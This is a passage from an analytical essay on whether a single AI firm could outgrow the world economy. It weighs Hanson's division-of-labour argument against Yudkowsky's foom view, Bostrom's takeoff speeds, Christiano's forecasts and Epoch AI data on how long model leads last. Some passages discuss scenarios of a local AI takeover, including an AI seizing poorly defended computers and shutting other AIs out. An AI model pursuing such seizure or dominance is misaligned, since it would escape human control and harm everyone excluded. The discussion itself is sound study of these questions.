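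This differs from the example by Aghion and colleagues, in which people kept two thirds of income, because Restrepo assumes that machines can eventually do every essential task. It also describes a distant limit. Restrepo estimated that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains could then perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, so on these very rough figures compute would have to grow about 100,000-fold to 10 million-fold to match human labour.

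Restrepo's result is about compute as a whole, and it doesn't imply that one firm will own it. He assumed a competitive economy in which every unit of compute earns the same amount. A firm with 20% of the compute would therefore receive about 20% of income in the long run, but a million small owners could equally well share that income. To pull ahead, a firm would have to expand its compute faster than everyone else for many years. Compute in the model also stands for energy when machines do physical work, so power companies could be among the owners.

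A company that develops AI but rents its computers does even worse in Restrepo's model. He treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work that everyone in the economy can use, so nobody earns anything from the recipe itself. A real developer could earn a great deal by keeping a better recipe to itself, but the model doesn't include this possibility. It also leaves out land and other resources that people can't make more of. If AI needed a lot of these, their owners would take some of the income, in line with Jones's observation that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

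### What lasting growth would require

If a firm's value added stays a steady fraction of its sales, its share of the economy is roughly its share of the markets it serves multiplied by those markets' share of total spending. The hypothetical firm with $50 billion of value added would have to increase its share of output 1,200-fold to produce half of a $120 trillion economy. If it has a quarter of its market today, capturing the rest would quadruple its share. The remaining factor of 300 has to come from serving markets that make up far more of the economy.

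Better AI for the same customers is unlikely to supply much of that, because spending on a product tends to fall as it gets cheaper, at the elasticities economists usually find. The firm would have to keep moving into work that is still expensive, faster than prices fall in the work it has already automated. It would also have to keep rivals with similar AI out of each new market, or most of the savings would go to its customers.

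## What is Robin Hanson's division-of-labour argument?

A firm that has to keep entering new markets needs a lasting advantage over the firms already in them. In November 2008, Hanson imagined a company with such an advantage, UberTool Corp, which owns a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

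Hanson was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it would surpass the rest of the world, which both men called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reading UberTool's business plan. The prize would be so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, so he asked what would convince them that the plan had even that chance.

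Tools improve one another all the time, and sometimes a group of them improves very quickly. Hanson thought these bursts usually run out. By his count, no more than three in human history had lasted long enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially. Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an invention on the scale of animal brains, human brains or industry. (Hanson's usual list includes farming, which Yudkowsky thought set too low a standard.)

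### The argument in numbered premises

Hanson spread his case against UberTool over several texts, written between 1999 and 2019. Put in order, it has seven premises:

1. Producers today owe most of their productivity to a worldwide division of labour, in which each of them depends on a great many others.
2. Useful tools, including AI, improve through many small advances, and most of those come from outside any one firm.
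3. A firm that cuts itself off therefore falls behind similar firms that trade.
4. A firm that trades shares its gains with suppliers and customers, and its competitors learn from what it does.
5. Unless a firm has a particular reason to make something itself, it does better to buy it. Most firms therefore stay narrow.
6. In the long run, a narrow firm grows only as fast as demand for its product.
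7. AI firms will face the same pressures as other firms.

If all seven hold, a successful AI firm may take over its niche, but most of the growth its AI makes possible will go to other firms.

Hanson left the sixth premise implicit. He wrote that firms tend to stay small unless they have a reason to be big, and that competitors can all survive if each adapts to a different niche. The limit on growth follows from these remarks and the arithmetic of niches, but Hanson didn't formulate it himself.

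In most of these texts, Hanson was also arguing against a more extreme scenario, in which a small team goes from obscurity to ruling the world, perhaps within weeks. His argument is harder to apply to a large company that trades normally and outgrows the economy for thirty years, because that company never has to do without other firms.

### Engelbart's laboratory

A team led by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart was the closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team did this for years, and in 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood the most powerful invention of his century long before most people did, but he never suggested that his team might take over the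 world.

By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that the team's tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving those same tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better after travelling forward in time and seeing a modern computer. To be effective, a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use such tools.

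A single laboratory, especially one that ran out of money, is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. People also did all the thinking at Engelbart's laboratory, however good their tools were. Yudkowsky argued that it failed because a better text editor only weakly helps people make further improvements, whereas an AI that redesigns itself directly increases its ability to do so. The case does support the more modest claim that being first with the right ideas doesn't give a firm all the small improvements needed to make them profitable.

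In 2010 Hanson made a similar point about cities. One estimate put the land in and around New York at $5.5 trillion in 2002. It was worth that much mainly because people there expected to gain from dealing with one another. Anyone who could create the same expectation on an empty plot of the same size could sell it for trillions. Yet nobody worries that a genius will work out the theory of cities, build a perfect one and buy up the world with the proceeds. Cities work because people have got many interdependent details right. Hanson thought minds were like this too, but Yudkowsky believed that intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights. The comparison with cities can't settle their disagreement, because it persuades only people who already think that minds improve like cities.

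### What lets one competitor dominate

Hanson also asked why the best firm in some industries is far ahead of the others, while in other industries it is barely ahead. He used lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples and came up with fifteen factors. These seven bear most directly on an AI firm:

| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage | Larger if winning once makes it easier to win again |
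| Lumpy design | Larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones |
| Network effects | Larger if people want to use whatever others use |
| Interdependence | Smaller if firms need one another's inputs, because suppliers share in the winner's gains |
| Information leaks | Smaller if competitors can find out what the best firm does and copy it |
| Shared standards | Smaller if similar designs make leaked information easier to use |
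| Niche density | Smaller if each competitor can adapt to a different niche |

Hanson thought these factors explained some of the big historical differences in how much of a lead pioneers gained. The form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller leads. He attributed these smaller leads mainly to information leaking more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards.

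Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, noting for example that many people can use the same design at once but can't all use the same computer. An AI that took over badly defended computers could then keep other AIs off them. The two largely agreed about which factors matter but disagreed about how much each would matter for AI, and the list doesn't help much with that because it gives no magnitudes.

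General-purpose AI would weaken the protection companies get from their niches. A lawnmower company is no threat to a phone company today, because knowing about lawnmowers is little help in making phones. If the same AI is better than anyone at designing both, the phone company is safe only if it can get AI that is about as good. But other companies would share in an AI firm's growth because the firm depends on them. Running AI takes large amounts of chips and electricity, so an AI firm that wants to expand has to pay its suppliers a lot, and even more if they are short of capacity.

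### Dreams of autarky

Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (2001) gives the most general version of the argument, and the debate book reprints parts of it. Autarky means producing everything one needs without trading. Hanson wrote that until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that came close to it. Now the goods in a shop, their parts and the materials in those parts all come from far away. Transporting them costs much less than people gain by letting each place specialise, even though it looks wasteful.

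Hanson suspected that futurists hadn't come to terms with this and kept imagining the future as a self-sufficient tribe. One of his examples was a general-purpose factory the size of a refrigerator that would build almost any product atom by atom from a few raw materials. Manufacturing was about 15% of GDP when he wrote, and the machines and buildings used for it were about 5%. Control over atoms would directly make only that 5% cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, somebody would have to automate everything else it involves, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, and fit it all into one device.

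He found the same mistake in what he called the local singularity, where a small group improves some technology so quickly that it takes over everything. The group's progress would have to depend only on advances in its own field, and it would have to be able to keep producing them at will. Those advances would also have to be enough to let it take over without progress anywhere else. He wrote, "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description". Chip design, for example, keeps getting harder, but it still advances because a richer world can spend more on it. He added that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

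Hanson claimed that autarky was less productive than trade, not that it was impossible. Small isolated groups keep getting more capable, but so do small groups that trade, and the trading groups stay far ahead. An isolated AI firm could therefore be extremely productive by today's standards and still lose to a firm that has similar AI and buys its chips from a specialist.

Hanson's essay wrongly predicted that software would collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass a Turing test by convincing someone chatting with it that it was human. Instead, a few companies have built single models that can hold a conversation on nearly any subject, while people still do a great deal of the work. Hanson underestimated how broad a single program would be, but this doesn't show that AI companies can do without everyone else, and so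 far they can't.

Shortly before Hanson posted extracts from the essay in their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had argued that some technologies could do away with their own supply chains. He guessed that someone in 1950 who was sent a modern computer couldn't use it to take over the world, because computing depends on chip factories that didn't exist yet. A factory that could copy itself wouldn't have that problem. Yudkowsky commented on the extracts that factories would gradually need fewer people. Hanson replied that production could be automated without all being done in one place, since different groups could each automate the part they were best at and send one another the results.

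Yudkowsky then pointed out that although sending information is extremely cheap, an ordinary computer did its own hard calculations instead of passing them to distant specialised machines. That was a reasonable observation in 2008, but computing has since moved in Hanson's direction, and people who use AI mostly send their requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

### The cost of isolation

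The economics behind Hanson's claim goes back to Adam Smith. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith described a workshop where ten men divided the steps of pin-making among themselves and produced about 48,000 pins a day. He thought an untrained man working alone could hardly have made twenty. Smith gave three reasons for the difference: workers get better at a task they repeat, they waste no time switching tasks, and they think of machines to make the work easier.

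Smith added that the size of the market limits specialisation. A nailer who made a thousand nails a day couldn't earn a living in a remote part of the Scottish Highlands, because his neighbours wouldn't buy that many in a year. A firm that refuses to trade faces the same limit, because its market is only as large as the firm itself.

A toy model gives a feel for what this might cost. Suppose output per worker is

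*y = A × n^0.1*

where *n* is the number of specialists who trade with one another and *A* stands for how good their tools are. Doubling the number of specialists then raises everyone's output by about 7%. The exponent is invented for illustration, not estimated from data.

A group of 5,000 workers who trade only among themselves produces 5,000^0.1 (about 2.3) times *A* per head. The same workers with the same tools produce about 7.9 times *A* per head if they are part of a trading population of a billion. Isolation therefore reduces their output per head by a factor of about 3.4. This factor depends heavily on the exponent. It is 1.8 with an exponent of 0.05 and 11.5 with an exponent of 0.2.

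UberTool's plan amounts to a bet that *A* will rise enough to make up for a small *n*. The bet isn't absurd, because if its tools got 20% better each year relative to everyone else's, 5,000 isolated workers would match the outside world's output per head in under seven years. But there would still be only 5,000 of them against a billion workers outside, so they would need to keep improving for a long time, or find a way to increase their number, before they could dominate any large industry.

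The model favours UberTool by assuming that isolation lowers the level of its output but doesn't slow the improvement of its tools. Hanson thought isolation would also slow that improvement, because the firm would miss most of the advances made elsewhere. The model therefore assumes an answer to the central dispute about foom, which is whether an AI firm could out-innovate the rest of the world.

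### Making and buying

The cost of isolation doesn't explain why a firm that trades should stay narrow, since it could buy some things and make a thousand others. Hanson took this up in 2019 in *How lumpy AI services?*, a response to Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler expected powerful AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task and often supplied by a different firm. Even learning how to do a task would be a separate service from doing it.

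Drexler's critics thought broader systems would outcompete narrower ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted that in computer vision and language, single systems trained on the whole problem had done better than systems that people designed in parts. It's also wasteful to build the same abilities separately for each service that needs them. Another critic, Peter McCluskey, thought having people divide a job such as curing cancer into safe pieces and check each one could delay the cure by hours or months.

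Hanson compared these critics to people who have expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Economists have studied for decades whether a firm should make something or buy it. A firm tends to do better making something itself when it has to coordinate that work tightly with its main decisions, or when it's hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Without such reasons, Hanson wrote, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He thought technology firms are large partly for reasons that have little to do with efficiency, such as taxes that fall on trade between firms but not on transfers inside them, and the fixed cost of complying with regulations.

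The critics have turned out to be closer to right about the breadth of AI systems. Drexler's examples of separate services included translation, image recognition and speech recognition, and one model can now do all of these. But Hanson's point about firms doesn't depend on this, because a company with a very broad model can still have a very narrow business. A company that only trains a model and sells access to it is as specialised as a lift manufacturer. Its niche, AI services, may become huge, but it would still buy nearly everything else it uses and leave its customers to run their own industries.

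George Stigler explained in 1951 why specialisation doesn't usually lead to monopoly. If costs fall as a firm produces more, the largest firm should undercut the others until it's the only one left. He argued that a firm does many different jobs, and only some of them get cheaper with scale. In a young industry, each firm has to do all of these jobs itself because nobody sells them. As the industry grows, it becomes worthwhile for a specialist to take over a job that benefits from scale and do it for every firm. If the industry later shrinks, the remaining firms take those jobs back.

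Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that AI firms will outsource more of their work to specialists as the industry grows. If leading AI firms were instead producing a growing share of their own chips, power and applications long after outsiders could supply them, that would be evidence against Hanson.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the size of the market usually isn't what limits specialisation. Large American cities, for instance, have many paediatricians, who would each have a separate speciality if only the market's size mattered. They don't divide the field that far because specialists have to coordinate, and they can misunderstand one another, shirk, or hold out for a better deal once others depend on them. A group of specialists should therefore grow only until the gain from one more member equals the extra cost of coordination.

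The toy model can include this. If every additional specialist lowers output per worker by a fixed amount *c*, then net output per worker is

*A × n^0.1 − c × n*

and halving *c* makes the best size of the group a little more than twice as large. Output per worker rises by about 8%.

AI may well lower coordination costs, but Becker and Murphy's theory applies equally to specialists within one firm and specialists spread across a thousand firms. Firms should become broader if AI mainly makes it easier to manage people and machines, but narrower if it mainly makes it easier to find suppliers, write contracts and check that others have kept to them. Hanson's argument needs the second effect to be at least about as strong as the first, and the theories of Smith, Stigler, and Becker and Murphy don't guarantee that.

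### Closed or open

UberTool has to choose how much to trade, and Hanson's premises make both extremes unattractive. If it trades very little, it has to make its own inputs and misses improvements by other firms. It also earns almost nothing, so its investors have to fund years of research. If it trades freely, it earns revenue and benefits from other firms' specialisation. But customers who buy its tools become more productive too, suppliers can charge more for whatever it needs most, and rivals see what's possible and start copying it.

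The leading AI companies sell access to their models. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, is about $100 billion. The page also cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market, about a thousandth of the world economy. Selling access helps pay for chips and research that a firm that kept its models to itself would struggle to afford. Every paying customer also gets some of the benefit, including customers in industries the AI companies might one day want to enter.

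But a firm could take a middle course. It could buy chips and electricity on the open market, keep its best AI to itself and use it to design medicines or run warehouses, then sell the medicines and the warehousing. It would have revenue and access to other firms' specialised products, and competitors could buy its medicines without getting its AI. A milder version is to sell last year's model and keep this year's for internal use.

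I don't think Hanson's dilemma rules this out. UberTool's secrecy was about its tools, and a firm can keep its tools secret while trading in everything else. It loses the improvements that outside users and developers would have contributed, a smaller loss than in the toy model. It also has to run businesses in many sectors, which brings the management problems that limit other conglomerates. The strategy works only while nobody else sells AI nearly as good. If a rival does, the existing drug and warehouse companies can buy that AI and combine it with what they already know.

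### A firm with its own specialists

A firm running millions of copies of an AI could divide labour among them. Each human surgeon takes more than a decade to train, but once an AI has learned a skill, the firm can copy the AI for the cost of the computers to run it. Some copies could specialise in contracts and others in metallurgy, and the same firm could own them all.

This objection is serious because it means the number of specialists in a firm no longer depends on how many people it employs. If each copy counts as one specialist in the toy model, a firm loses less from isolation as it grows. The next table compares a closed firm with one that has the same workers but also trades with a billion outside specialists.

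| Specialists inside the firm | Output per worker if the firm trades, relative to staying closed |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.4 times |
| 1 million | 2.0 times |
| 100 million | 1.27 times |
| 1 billion | 1.07 times |
| 10 billion | 1.01 times |

In this model the firm always does better by trading, but at a billion copies it loses only about 7% by staying closed, which it might accept to keep its methods secret. The division of labour therefore hinders a small firm trying to grow large on its own much more than it hinders a firm already as large as the rest of the economy.

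Counting copies may overstate how well an isolated AI firm would do, because a million copies that all know the same things don't add a million kinds of expertise. It may also understate it, because two of Smith's three reasons for specialising may hardly apply to AI. An AI doesn't need years of practice at one job to stay good at it, and it can switch tasks almost instantly. If a generalist AI is nearly as good as a specialised one, the exponent in the model should be lower, and isolation would be less of a disadvantage at any size.

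Hanson's side can reply that a firm specialising in thinking can't replace everything a manufacturer buys. Suppose an ordinary manufacturer spends $100 on each unit it makes, with $60 going to its own workforce and $40 to chips, energy and materials. An AI firm that does the workforce's job for a tenth of the cost spends $6 plus the same $40 on inputs, or $46 in total. If it makes the inputs itself at 3.4 times the market price, its total rises to $142, and it is less competitive than the ordinary manufacturer despite having the best AI in the industry. To undercut the manufacturer while making all its own inputs, it has to produce them for less than 2.35 times the market price.

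The example also shows that cheap AI shifts a firm's costs towards bought inputs, which make up 40% of the ordinary manufacturer's costs but 87% of the AI firm's. The better its AI gets, the more the firm's remaining costs depend on how well other companies make chips and generate power. The firm also needs knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what the ground is like at a building site or which of a customer's demands are negotiable. Copies of the AI in a data centre can't work that out through more reasoning, so the firm has to collect it on the spot or pay people who already have it.

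This reply is convincing for an AI firm that has only software, but weaker for one that also has good robots. Hanson wrote in 2001 that the self-contained factory would require AI far more advanced than anything that existed then, so sufficiently advanced AI would remove one of his objections to it. Yudkowsky also expected the largest gain to come from automating the last steps that people do, because the whole process has to wait for people as long as they do any of the work. A firm whose AI works a hundred times faster than people might find human suppliers too slow, even if they are cheap.

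A firm can also grow while depending on suppliers. If many companies compete to sell it electricity, it can buy as much as it needs at close to cost and keep the rest of its revenue as value added. Suppliers get a large part of its gains only if they control something scarce, such as the most advanced chips or a site with spare power. Hanson is right that gains spread through trade, but how much they spread depends on who has more bargaining power.

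### Which premises are empirical

The premise that a firm's niche limits its growth is mostly arithmetic. The other six are claims about how the economy works, and evidence could disprove any of them.

Economic history strongly supports the claim that specialisation and trade made people rich, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for a single firm. If the exponent in the toy model were 0.05 instead of 0.2, isolation would be an inconvenience rather than a disaster. Researchers could learn about the size of the effect from firms that suddenly lost their suppliers, for example through sanctions, if they could separate that loss from the other damage sanctions do.

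The claim that progress comes in small pieces is also testable. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson cited as evidence that the few most-cited papers in any academic field account for a fairly small fraction of its citations, and that records of the best locomotives since about 1800 show no jump that makes up much of the total improvement. He said he would reconsider if he saw single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs.

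In the same interview, Hanson said most of the value in tools lies in fairly specific ones, and he expected intelligence to work the same way. He put human-level AI at least a century away. The breadth of current models is evidence against his view of intelligence and makes his forecast look much too slow. Neither the view nor the forecast is one of the seven premises, but both made it easier to believe that AI firms would behave like other firms. If intelligence were a collection of narrow tools that took centuries to assemble, thousands of companies would have time to specialise in different parts of it.

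The remaining premise, that AI firms will face the same pressures as other firms, is a forecast. Evidence from past firms can't confirm it, because none of them could copy its best workers. The premise would start to look wrong if a leading AI company stopped selling its best model and earned most of its income from businesses it ran with that model, while specialists using the best AI they could buy kept losing business to it.

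## Can one firm improve its AI faster than the rest of the world improves its own?

A general-purpose AI firm can keep winning markets from specialists only while its AI stays clearly better than any they can buy. To pull further ahead, it has to improve its AI faster than everyone else improves theirs. In a 2014 response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson explained why he doubted that a single project could do this.

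Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that this could greatly speed up the world's growth. He objected to the idea that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could overtake everyone else within weeks. The rest of the world is trying to innovate too, so a project can outgrow it only by innovating faster. Better software helps people write better software, but this gives a project little advantage if outsiders benefit nearly as much. The project would lose revenue by keeping its improvements secret, as UberTool would.

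The larger a firm's share of the world's AI research, the smaller the productivity advantage it needs. If it does 1% of the research, its researchers must be 99 times as productive as outsiders to produce as many improvements as everyone else combined. With 10% they must be nine times as productive, and with 25% only three times. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger against a small team than against a company that already does a large part of the world's research.

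A firm can also improve its AI faster than the rest of the world by learning from others while keeping its own discoveries secret. Suppose ten equal firms each make ten improvements a year, and nine of them share everything while the tenth shares nothing. The secretive firm can use 100 improvements a year and each of the others only 90, so its AI improves about 11% faster. This advantage lasts only until the other nine stop sharing with it.

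### Intelligence as a collection of modules

Hanson expected leads to stay small mainly because he saw intelligence as the average ability to do many mental tasks, each using several specialised parts, or modules. A system that is good at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and people have to improve most of them separately. With 1,000 equally important modules, doubling the quality of one raises the average by only 0.1%.

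Hanson compared the hope for one decisive invention to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry, but industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had also never seen any choice of architecture, meaning a system's overall design, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

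Hanson expanded on this in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage, which lists fifteen reasons to doubt a sudden local explosion. Several concern innovation in general. Hanson claimed that society underfunds research somewhat but not vastly, that basic research doesn't produce most economic progress, and that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress. He also claimed that intelligence isn't vastly more useful for research than for other work. If it were, a firm with slightly smarter AI might leap ahead in research while barely outperforming others in other work.

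The list summarizes Hanson's position more than it proves it. He explained each reason in a few words and gave citations for only some of them. A reader complained that the cited works supported the claims less strongly than Hanson's wording suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Single ideas can also matter more than the module view suggests. Malcolm McLean used existing ships, trucks and ports, but he changed how the world trades by making the container, rather than the goods inside it, the unit of transport. Other shipping companies could use containers too, so the idea didn't give him lasting control over world trade.

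### The case for a decisive lead

Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends mainly on how fast AI improves. AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days (a fast takeoff), over months or years (a moderate one), or over decades or longer (a slow one). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. After a point he called the crossover, the AI does most of the work of improving itself. If takeoff lasts three months and the second project is a year behind, the first will finish before the second starts, but if takeoff lasts ten years, several projects will be in the middle of it at once. Bostrom expected the gaps between projects to resemble those between countries building their first nuclear weapons or rockets, which were often years long.

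Hanson complained that Bostrom assumed an explosion was likely without arguing for it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already tried to say what such an argument would need. He asked how much each improvement to an AI helps it make the next one. He used the example of *k*, the number nuclear engineers use to determine whether a chain reaction will grow. If a 10% improvement leads to another 5%, then 2.5% and so on, *k* is 0.5 and the gains add up to only 20%. If *k* is 1.2, each round brings a larger gain than the last.

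Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

- An intelligence fizzle, with *k* below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, so self-improvement soon runs out.
- An intelligence combustion, with *k* slightly above 1. Growth speeds up gradually, and the world economy contributes far more to AI progress than any one AI does. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
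- An intelligence explosion, with *k* well above 1 and quick reinvestment. One AI improves vastly before others can react.

The speed of each round matters as much as *k*. In the first nuclear reactor, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. Without that dependence, the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting its software or renting more computers can go through many rounds while the new chip factory that another AI needs is still being built.

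Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that small changes to a mind can have large effects. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains apparently didn't get exponentially harder. People later invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains. An AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

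Hanson read the same history differently. He thought human brains differed only modestly from those of other primates, and that people got ahead mainly by sharing culture. A small change in the brain could have made learning from others worthwhile, after which knowledge accumulated. On this account, the change had an enormous effect by letting a whole population learn from one another. That makes human history a poor precedent for one secretive firm, unless the firm's AIs are themselves such a population.

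*k* also has no bearing on which firm benefits. If every leading firm has AI with *k* above 1, all of them speed up. A critic in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argued that a superintelligent AI could build a highly productive economy from scratch, whatever the rest of the world did. A commenter replied that this uses the AI's superiority to explain the period before it became superior. The reply is fair, because although such an AI might well do without everyone else, that doesn't explain how one firm gets it while its competitors are still far behind.

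### Christiano's intermediate view

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to improve itself but doubted that one firm would achieve this alone. In a 2022 discussion, he described improving AI as one of many jobs people do, and he saw no reason for AI to master it long before the others. He guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, though he admitted the numbers were made up. Even within research, he thought people would still be useful for some parts of a project after AI took over others. He expected progress to accelerate over years, not Hanson's decades or Yudkowsky's weeks, and improvements to spread between firms much as they do now.

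Christiano expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work, with a median guess of about $1 trillion. He expected the best systems to come from large laboratories spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. He thought new ideas about how to use large models might cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred.

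Under these forecasts, a tiny team could not take over the world, but a few very large firms could still pull further ahead of everyone else. Christiano thought a significant fraction of the profit would go to firms that train large models or build the computing clusters that run them.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view replied that science often advances suddenly. People didn't evolve separate abilities for astrophysics, economics and biochemistry, yet all three appeared within a few centuries. An AI that becomes good enough for one science might therefore become good enough for the others at about the same time. This would make a lead more valuable while it lasts, but rivals could still reach the same level soon afterwards.

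### Does the module premise hold for today's models?

Today's language models have a wide range of abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each ability needs its own separately built module. Some critics of economic thinking about AI go further and predict that specialised AIs won't need to trade with one another. People trade knowledge because no one can know all of it, but AIs could copy skills directly and merge into something like a single mind.

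That prediction goes well beyond what current systems can do. A model still needs instructions, documents and background for each job, and it can take in only a limited amount at once. Researchers also haven't found a reliable way for a model to keep learning from every job without forgetting earlier lessons. A firm might run one underlying model everywhere but still need thousands of copies, each with different information.

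*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, reaches a mixed verdict:

| Question | Whose view the review favours |
|---|---|
| Would AI arrive before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky |
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who thought not |
| Would improvements made by one AI project help others? | Hanson |
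| Could different AIs share what they have learned? | Hanson |
| Would progress depend heavily on computing power? | Hanson |
| Would one simple design work across many fields? | Undecided |

The review leaves the last question undecided because it found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalise. One commenter disagreed and thought Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on general architectures. Who predicted what matters less for the module premise than the fact that a fairly simple design now works in a great many fields. A good change to that design can improve performance in almost all of them at once, which would not be possible with Hanson's thousands of separate modules.

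His related claim that progress consists of many small steps has held up better. The review cites Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones. The models' abilities are general, but improving them still seems to involve many small details.

Commenters also challenged the claim that AIs can share what they have learned. Developers can't easily transfer one language model's internal knowledge to another, and they mostly train new models instead of adding to old ones. A company can train its model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, but the answers contain only part of the other model's knowledge. AI research ideas spread much more easily than models' internal knowledge. Most AI systems now use a similar design, the transformer, so a discovery about how to train it can help speech recognition, image analysis and rival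 language models. Employees can also take ideas with them when they change jobs.

Hanson was right that AI would need a lot of computing power, which weakens one argument that a single firm could pull ahead but strengthens another. If Yudkowsky had been right that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008 or even 1996, a small group with the right insight might have surprised everyone. Heavy computing needs make this much less likely, but they also limit the contest to organisations that can afford the computers. A leading firm could then spend its revenue on more computing and use it to improve its AI, without needing any secret insight.

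### How long do leads last?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI used it to measure how long each top-scoring model kept its lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders by June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

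The seven-week figure makes the leading firm's position look less stable than it was, because it measures leads by models, and a company can replace its own record-holder. In the dated list of records that Epoch AI published later in 2026, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times over the same period. OpenAI held it on about 86% of days. After GPT-4's long lead, OpenAI had three more unbroken runs of about 200, 216 and 180 days.

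However, OpenAI's leads were often small. Its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, nearly 6 points above the best model any competitor had released. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this lead was equivalent to about five months of progress. Forty-seven days later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. It is uncertain whether Claude Fable 5 really took the lead, because the 0.8-point gap is well within the margin of error and GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead in an earlier edition of the index.

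Other companies are further behind, but not by years. The delays below come from comparing their scores with the dates when the record first passed the same level.

| Company | Model, with release date in 2026 | Score | Delay behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | 154.3 | 6.9 months |
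| xAI | Grok 4.5, 8 July | 153.9 | 6.9 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731, 31 July | 154.4 | 7.6 months |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter even more for a firm that hopes to dominate other sectors, because existing businesses can adopt them without buying anything from the leader. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, counting an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score strictly higher. Epoch had estimated a lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

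The true delay may be longer, since developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds a delay of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. But some of the private tests weren't fully private, and outside companies hosting the open models may have run them badly. On a separate test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models are about seven months behind.

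A delay of four to ten months is too short for a firm to build thousands of factories or take over a regulated profession. In software, it might be long enough to win customers who then find it costly to switch. How much a delay matters also depends on how fast AI improves. If some measure of AI quality triples every year, a firm four months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If quality instead grew a hundredfold every year, the same lead would make its AI 4.6 times as good. Faster improvement could therefore turn an ordinary lead into a large one, unless it also helped rivals catch up sooner.

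### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A leader could gain more from its lead if its AI did the research for the next version. How much this helps depends on how much of the work still has to wait for people, computers or experiments. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)*

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI does it 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
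|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
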